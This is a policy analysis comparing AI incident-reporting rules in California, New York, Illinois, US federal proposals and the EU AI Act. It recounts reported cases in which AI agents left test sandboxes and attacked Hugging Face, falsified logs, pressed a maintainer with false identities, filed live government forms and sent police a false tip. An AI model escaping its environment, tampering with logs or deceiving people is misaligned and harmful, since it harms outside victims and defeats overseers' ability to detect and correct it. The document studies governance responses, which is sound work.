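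GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, also wants developers to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. Its September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, argues that the reporting laws seem to have gaps, because the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements. But California's reports are confidential, so the public would not have learned of an incident from them even if every company had filed. Snow's statement to the legislature is better evidence of a gap.

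*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a bargain. The state lets companies design their own safety practices, and in return it gets evidence about risk that it can check. (One of the writers has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic.) The study defends the act as a first step and says that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If the state is meant to get evidence in return for giving companies this freedom, not requiring a report of the OpenAI breach is an embarrassing omission.

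### Models below the threshold

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report incidents that involve its frontier models and only encourages it to report others. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations. If it was below, OpenAI might not have had to report even a death, unless a model above the threshold was also involved.

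This problem will probably get worse as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes 3×10^26 operations to train today would take 7.5×10^25 in two years, and an incident involving it would no longer be reportable, although the model would be just as capable. The legislature anticipated something like this, warning in the act's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

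LawAI would attach the duty to the developer instead. A company that has trained one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already has similar wording. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers general-purpose models of any size and includes property losses from stolen weights. That broader definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not change what their employer has to report.

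Even the amended duty would miss many incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer to file a report. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents. A legal duty is difficult to apply here because the people who know most about the incident may have caused it, so victims and outside researchers would have to do much of the reporting.

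### After the report arrives

A report with the four required items would give Cal OES fairly little information about the breach. LawAI complains that SB 53 does not let the office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

The fullest outside account of the breach came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reported that OpenAI confined their inquiry to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged having noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They could describe what the agents did, but not what the company knew and when, which a court would want to establish.

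Under LawAI's proposal, Cal OES could compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules specifying which data a developer must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source. The breach illustrates the need for both preserved data and better tracing. Some of the agents had tampered with the logs an investigator would start from, and Hugging Face knew it was under attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

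Other developers may have the same weakness in their test environments, but SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to send them the report. LawAI would permit confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same failure. GovAI would require developers to plan their repairs and share the lessons across the industry, and someone would check afterwards that the repairs had been made.

More reporting also means more legal exposure for the company that reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attacks, so a company may still end up in court even if no one demanded a filing from it. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would protect a developer from some sanctions if it reported early and candidly. Waiving state penalties for near misses would sacrifice little and might bring in reports that would otherwise never arrive. Protection from victims'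 claims would be much harder to justify, because Hugging Face would then have to absorb its own losses in exchange for OpenAI's candour.

### The case for a high threshold

Cal OES has defended the act as it stands, with a spokesperson telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is surely right, since AI companies lose laptops and receive fraudulent emails like other companies, and the state would learn nothing about dangerous models from reports of these. But the proposals from LawAI and GovAI concern what models do and who gains access to their weights, so they would also exclude most of these incidents.

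The more serious worry is that agents often misbehave in small ways. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2026. Agents took unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

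Ten out of 122 is about 8%. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 such runs a year would send Cal OES about 410 reports. The ordinary rate is presumably much lower, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. At a hundredth of the institute's rate, the same developer would send about four reports a year. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, and the act requires the office to review every report from a developer.

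The number of reports would depend on how the law counts incidents. The Hugging Face breach could be one incident if the law counts attacks, or 700 if it counts agents. A sensible rule would count attacks. LawAI's categories would also produce very different numbers of reports. Autonomous attacks on outsiders should be fairly rare, but "circumvention of its developer's controls" could happen every day, because a coding agent that finds another way to finish its task after a command is blocked has arguably circumvented a control.

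One option is to require prompt reports when an agent affects someone outside the company, and quarterly totals of contained cases. The totals could go in the quarterly risk reports that LawAI already wants in place of the present summaries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels for other events. Singer and colleagues count how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

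So far, the likelier problem seems to be too few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first annual summary may contain little. It will presumably leave out the Hugging Face breach, which will be well known in the field by then, because it covers only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

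### The governor's order and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom responded on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the AI safety laws. The agency had to consider, among other things, independent checks on developers' filings, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those that large developers had recently reported. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that advocates of tighter rules wanted a lower reporting threshold for the same reason. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the definition in SB 53 did not change.

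The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the deadline. Gillian Hadfield, who has long argued for a national registry of large models, was one of its four outside advisers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's proposals, which include expanded incident reporting and state power to shut down a model in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance after any emergency shutdown. The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills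 from December 7.

The shorter deadline would help most if a second report were required. Two days after discovering its part in the breach, OpenAI might have been able to report that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and that it was still working out how. Later findings about falsified logs and 700 participants would have belonged in an amended report, which is optional under SB 53. If the legislature changed only the deadline, the state would get reports sooner, but they would contain less information.

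A federal scheme could also replace California's. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent or stricter. In October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a process, but Cal OES could not yet adopt that process as a standard.

### A specimen report on the breach

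The table shows what OpenAI might have written if the deception category, or a reformed law, had required a report. The entries come from public accounts of the breach. The first four rows are the items listed in current law. The others combine the LawAI and GovAI proposals with the fields that Eurasia Review suggested for near-miss reports: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The last column marks fields that a proposal implies but does not name.

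| Field | Specimen entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June to July 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. | Current law |
| Why it qualifies | Agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI would have to accept that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. | Current law |
| Short and plain statement | During an internal test, AI agents left an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. | Current law |
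| Internal use of a frontier model | Yes, in an internal evaluation. OpenAI would have to confirm that a model above 10^26 operations took part. | Current law |
| Models and stage | GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, and an unreleased internal model under evaluation. | Implied by LawAI and GovAI |
| Assignment | Solve an internal cybersecurity test. | Eurasia Review |
| Boundary crossed | The isolation of the test environment, then Hugging Face's access controls. | Eurasia Review |
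| Agents involved | About 1,200, of which some 700 joined the attack, with an account of how OpenAI checked logs that agents had altered. | Implied by GovAI |
| First warning and discovery | Irregular activity in May. OpenAI to give the date on which it linked the attack to its test. | Implied by LawAI's duty to detect incidents |
| Containment | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI identified its own role days later. | Eurasia Review |
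| Effects | Part of Hugging Face's infrastructure compromised. No known injuries. In July it was unclear whether customer or partner data had been taken. | Eurasia Review |
| Evidence kept | OpenAI to list the logs, transcripts and model versions it has preserved, for at least five years. | LawAI, GovAI |
| Investigation | METR and Redwood Research, covering June 26 to July 13 only. The state could order a wider inquiry. | LawAI, GovAI |
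| Repairs | Planned fixes, with dates, and a later check that OpenAI has made them. | GovAI |
| Others to warn | Developers whose test environments have the same weakness. | LawAI, GovAI |

OpenAI would probably resist the row on first warning and discovery more than any other, since an entry about May would help anyone suing over what happened in July. The voluntary investigation also provided the least information for this row.

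The last row leaves out the businesses that were building products on GPT-5.6 Sol that month. Under LawAI's amendments, other developers could get a confidential alert, but deployers would get only anonymised public findings, which would not name Sol. A deployer would still depend on OpenAI's announcements or the press to learn that the model in its product had been involved in the attack.

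## Filing rules in New York, Illinois and Washington

From January 1, 2027, New York will publish a list of the companies that train the largest AI models. Illinois has adopted the same idea and added yearly outside audits. California's SB 53 does not provide for such a list. No federal statute requires AI developers to file reports, although in October 2026 the White House demanded that they disclose incidents immediately.

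### New York's list of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's SB 53, and she signed the amended text in March 2026. Most of the final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), therefore follows SB 53 closely, including in its definition of a critical safety incident. The main addition is a disclosure statement.

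A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's identity and trading names, its main address and New York offices, its owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Few large listed companies have such an owner, so the rule will reveal much more about the ownership of private AI companies than of large listed ones.

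The developer must refile every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. If a statement is false, the office can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct it. The same daily penalty applies to a company that never files. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A client alert by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations that carry these larger penalties.

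Large developers also pay the office's running costs in pro rata shares, but the act does not specify the basis for calculating them. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies qualified, equal shares would be $1 million each. Shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies, so a company with revenue just over $500 million would pay much less than it would under equal shares.

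The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Excluding only those details suggests that it may also publish the rest of the statement. If it does, a deployer could use the list to find out who owns the company behind a model and where to send a claim. Like China's public list, the list would contain no information about the model's hazards.

As in California, the act gives private parties no new right to sue but lets them keep their existing remedies. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm from a critical safety incident. A likely candidate is the business that put the model into its product.

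### When the 72 hours start

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Suppose an engineer reads logs on Monday morning that clearly show a reportable incident, and the company's lawyers confirm it on Friday. The report is due on Thursday if the deadline runs from the engineer's discovery, or the following Monday if it runs from the lawyers' decision. A company might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, but then the second trigger would have almost no purpose.

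Neither trigger requires anyone to read the logs. Because New York kept California's definition, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable in New York either. The first report needs only the four short items California requires, and later amendments are optional.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. From January 2028, it will report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymised totals and any changes it recommends to the act.

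The office's power to make rules could matter more than the shorter deadline. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and the act mentions information gathered after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. The office could arguably use this power to collect release reports in a dated public archive, which would give New York a register of models as well as companies. It is less clear whether the office could require reports of near misses, because the legislature fixed the definition of an incident.

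No draft rules appear to be public yet, less than a month before the act takes effect. The office had no name when the law firm Davis Polk (2026) advised developers to watch for its rules.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. If the danger is imminent, the deadline is 24 hours, as in the other two states. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before operating, and the emergency management agency publishes a list of those that have filed.

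Sending every incident report directly to the attorney general may discourage candor, because the attorney general can take the developer to court. In New York, the office decides whether to forward a report, which may make developers slightly more willing to admit uncertainty or fault.

Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the rules on safety frameworks. This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both state offices. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

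State officials might see more than the public does. KPMG notes that Illinois exempts state-held unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests, which would be unnecessary if officials could never obtain them.

Legislators in other states had tried to require audits and given up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that an early version of New York's act required audits but that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Instead of audits, both final laws require only that developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

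The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and what the developer has to show them. KPMG's summary mentions no qualification except independence and no list of records that the auditor must see. (KPMG is one of the world's largest audit firms and could compete for this work.)

### What an auditor can confirm

An auditor with access to a developer's files can check things outsiders can't, such as whether the company ran the risk assessments its framework promises, whether it ran them before release, and whether anyone acted on the results. It could also compare the company's internal incident log with its reports to the state. These checks could give the states the evidence they need to penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

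The company still writes its own framework, so an audit of compliance shows little about whether the framework's promises are adequate. If a framework promises thorough tests for help with biological weapons but only a cursory check on agents that stray onto real websites, an auditor could truthfully find full compliance while the agents keep straying.

Unreported incidents are even harder to find, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, an outside research group.

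It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

An auditor who relied on random samples would have had little chance of finding any of them. If each incident appeared in one transcript, the chance that a sample of 100,000 would include at least one of the four is roughly

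4 × 100,000 ÷ 481,000,000 ≈ 0.08%

or about one in 1,200. An auditor would therefore need a targeted search, probably with tools and logs from the developer, and in Anthropic's case the reviewer was the same family of models as the one under review. Still, the fourth incident is a good argument for outside scrutiny. Anthropic found it because it was preparing its records for someone else.

Repeating a test may not settle the question either. Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation and found that newer models took harmful actions less often than older ones, but still at what it called concerning rates. In every such case, the model had first stated that its environment was simulated. The company is cautious about what this implies for real systems, and an auditor would have to be too.

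Auditor independence is partly a financial problem. Under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor, as public companies hire their accountants, but the auditor has far fewer possible clients. KPMG estimates that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds. If there are six, an auditor that loses one of them over a harsh report loses a sixth of its possible market. New York's cost-sharing rule suggests a better arrangement: the state would choose the auditor and recover the fee from the developers. This would probably need new legislation.

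Limits on access can also compromise an auditor's independence. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. A company with that much control over the scope could get a clean report even from an honest auditor.

Six AI companies also signed a voluntary, one-page White House Accord on September 29, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They agreed to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. President Donald Trump called the principles "morally binding". A signatory that skipped its audit would probably not break the law unless it misled the public about the audit. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive safety claims.

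### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's next disclosure is a good test of the reporting rules, because the incidents were real but did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described models that had exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data and limits on a web tool. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

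The State Department identified itself as one of them. A model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that one was filed in May and 19 in August. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* explains that the model went to the real site either because the practice form had failed to open or because the model had closed it by accident.

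Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

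None of this would be reportable under the state laws. The models hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe. The false tip was misleading, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer, and Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content for its task.

A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because most of the delay that angered the police came from poor detection. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days. New York's 72-hour period would have started only after that, on September 28, and expired on October 1.

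Anthropic told the White House on October 9 about incidents it had discovered in late September, according to an official statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The delay was at least nine days, longer than 72 hours. The statement described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, while Anthropic described minimal real-world impact. A reporting form that requires only a short and plain statement from the developer would record Anthropic's description.

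### The White House demand

The White House responded the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced on October 4, told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The administration now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The task force described reporting and fixing such behaviour as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News noted that no one had specified how the government would check compliance or punish a company that ignored the demand.

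The demand seems to have no basis in statute. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* said in September that federal law has no general requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some narrower duties apply, such as those for breaches of health and financial data.

Officials have acted as if the legal duty did not yet exist. On October 17, the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches and hacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

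A president may be able to find a legal basis for requiring AI developers to report to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report safety test results before release. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) explained that the requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. Trump revoked the underlying executive order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

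Companies may comply with the new demand anyway. In June the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, so developers have reason to stay on good terms with officials. But a report made for that reason is not legally a filing, because no statute requires it.

The federal government has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that it contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even confirm that one had taken place.

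The task force plans to develop protocols for reporting security breaches, hacks and other problems. According to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*, its first meeting did not discuss new laws or regulations. Its recommendations are due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after the task force was created and a month after New York's act takes effect.

### Bills in Congress

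Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Congress might therefore not be notified until about nine days after the developer's discovery.

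Moran's announcement, reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists events that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would mostly not cover. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have to report these events even if no one had been injured. They would also have to supplement their first report as they learned more, which is optional in California and New York.

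The bill would cover models based on their capabilities, using thresholds the department sets after consulting developers and researchers. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed computation threshold, but a developer could not know whether it had to report until the department made its designations.

The visa applications would probably not qualify as evasion of oversight. The model used a live form because the practice copy was unavailable, and it does not seem to have been hiding from anyone. Commerce could perhaps define the term broadly enough to include such cases, but it would then receive many reports of software errors.

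A Senate bill, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power instead. Companies with at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI would have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would cover some contractors that only use a big developer's model, so a deployer could have its own reporting duty. Neither bill has become law.

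| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would it cover the visa applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Probably not |
| White House demand | Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Yes, but with no clear legal force |
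| Moran's bill | Commerce Department | Seven days | Probably not |
| S. 5601 | Pentagon | 72 hours | Only if they posed an acute national security risk |

### One federal channel or several state ones

Developers complain about having to satisfy several states at once, and a serious incident in 2027 could well require separate reports to California, New York and Illinois. Those reports add a small burden because each can be a page long. Audit rules or definitions of an incident that differ between states would add a much larger one.

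The stronger argument for a federal channel is that a federal body could do more with a report. Anthropic's models had used websites belonging to federal, state and local agencies. An emergency management office in Illinois is poorly placed to warn the State Department or a police force in Pennsylvania. A federal body could also notice that two companies had reported the same weakness, and share classified information that state officials may not see. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department pass reports to intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

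States are currently the only US authorities that legally require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents as such. Depending on federal executive action is risky, since the order behind the 2024 federal rule lasted only about a year after reporting began. A new president cannot repeal a state statute, although the state's legislature can.

CSIS also argues that state laws let the country test several designs before Congress chooses one. Illinois will show whether audits produce anything useful, and New York will show whether companies can report within 72 hours. CSIS thinks Congress should learn from these results and then legislate nationally. This seems right, provided that the states publish enough detail to compare the designs, since three annual reports of anonymised totals would be of little help.

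Congress may not act soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect pressure for AI legislation but say its form is still unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They suggest that the states may move faster.

### What a federal law would do to a state register

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. The Trump administration has been working towards preempting state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order told the Commerce Department to identify those at odds with federal policy. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The Commerce Department's review was to cover reporting duties imposed on developers, according to *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (Shapiro, 2026). In March 2026 the White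 House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal the RAISE Act. Only a court or Congress could stop New York from enforcing it. In August, KPMG still considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three state laws.

If Congress preempted state rules, the effect on state registers would depend on the statute's wording. A clause limited to incident reporting would end the reports to New York's office but might leave the disclosure statements, the public list and the Illinois audits in place. A clause covering all state regulation of frontier developers would probably end those too. The old records would still exist and could serve as evidence, but nobody would have to update them. A deployer who consulted New York's list two years later might find outdated ownership and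 address details.

New York's act already offers a less destructive option. Like Cal OES, its office may accept a substantially equivalent or stricter federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rule. A developer that chose the federal route would notify the office and send it a copy of each report when filing with the federal authorities. Breaking the federal rule would also violate New York's act. The state would keep its record and its power to penalise, and the developer would not have to write a separate state report.

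KPMG's comparison shows a similar option in all three states, but no current federal rule clearly qualifies. The White House demand is stricter than New York's rule on timing and covers far more behaviour, but it is doubtful that a statement to the press with no prescribed contents counts as a guidance document. If Congress passed Moran's bill, its seven-day deadline would satisfy California's 15-day limit but would be more than twice New York's 72 hours, so New York's office might have to refuse recognition.

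The office would also have to withdraw its recognition if a later administration weakened the federal rule so that it no longer met New York's conditions. Developers would then have to file their reports with the state again.

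## Incident reports and the public database in the European Union

The European Union already has a single reporting channel of the kind Congress is considering. Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission that can fine them. The office keeps the reports confidential. The EU's AI Act also provides for a public database, but it covers products such as hiring software and credit-scoring tools. Companies don't have to register most of these products until December 2027.

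### Five kinds of record

A developer's first filing under the act is a notification to the Commission, which Article 52 requires within two weeks of a model passing the computation threshold for "systemic risk" (large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most capable models), or of the developer learning that it will. The 400-billion-parameter example model would cross 10^25 operations about a fifth of the way through its training, and a developer that had planned the run would know this before training began. The Commission could therefore hear of a model months before customers do. The Commission must publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The act sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether one has been published.

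A developer that has signed the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also sends the AI Office a model report before release. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with the act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. A Californian release report contains similar information but is published on the company's own website. The code calls for a public summary of the European report only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

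Article 55 covers incidents involving models with systemic risk, and Article 73 covers those involving high-risk AI systems, which are finished products used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, policing or medicine. Under Article 73, the company that supplies the product reports to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident happened. That company has often built its product on another company's model, so one accident could lead to two reports, each from a different company to a different regulator.

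The remaining record is the database of high-risk systems under Articles 49 and 71.

| Record | Who files | Who can read it | Who updates or corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Developer | The Commission. The public sees only the list of models. | The Commission maintains the list. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation. |
| Model report under the code | Developer that signed the code | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Developer, when new evidence undermines the report |
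| Incident report on a model | Developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Developer, in interim and final reports |
| Incident report on a high-risk system | Supplier of the system | National market surveillance authority | Supplier, in follow-up reports |
| Database entry | Supplier, and public bodies that use the system | Anyone, except for entries on policing, migration and border control | Whoever made the entry |

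### The public database

The database is the record most like a land or company register. A supplier must enter its name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. For most systems, the supplier must also attach the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A search could therefore turn up an official, public warning about a particular hiring tool. China's list contains nothing similar, and New York's will not either.

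The required fields do not include the general-purpose model inside the product, although a Chinese product has to display that information. If a developer discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, an employer could not search the database for the hiring tools that depend on that model.

A supplier that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, perhaps because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, must still register it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act to drop this requirement. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused and settled for a simpler registration procedure. They were right to keep the requirement, because without it a company that wrongly exempted itself would leave no public record of having done so.

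The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to comply with those rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

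The start date for incident reports on high-risk systems is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the act, which contains both the registration duty and the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 73, which requires the incident reports, is in a later chapter. On a literal reading, suppliers have had to report incidents since August 2026, sixteen months before the first rules that determine whose products are high-risk take effect. A regulator would struggle to enforce the duty in the meantime. The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 does not resolve this, because the Commission issued it for consultation in 2025, when Article 73 and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were both due to apply from August 2026.

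The act does not treat people as knowing what the database contains. It also gives outsiders no special procedure for correcting a false entry, although anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority.

### The incident form and its deadlines

The Commission published its form for incidents involving models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the Code of Practice, which sets a different deadline for each type of harm, counted from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The deadlines in the table come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the form by the law firm act legal.

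| First report due within | Type of harm |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it does to report a hack. The deadlines presumably reflect how much an authority can still do, since an early warning might stop an attack that is still spreading.

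The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If the developer does not yet know something, it must say so in the report. A root cause analysis can come later, as can any related patterns found in monitoring, including data on near misses. Even this first report would give the AI Office considerably more information than California's four short items.

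Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an interim report every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Suppose a developer learns on July 18 that its agents have broken into another company's servers:

- July 23: first report
- August 20 and September 17: interim reports
- September 30: the developer resolves the incident
- November 29: last day for the final report

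The AI Office would have a basic account within five days and a full one after about four and a half months. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

act legal criticises the form for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, interim or final. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for Article 73, has such a field. It also asks for separate dates for the incident, its detection and when the company realised it had to report. The only dates in act legal's list of required contents for a model incident are the incident's start and end, which are not enough to tell whether a report was late.

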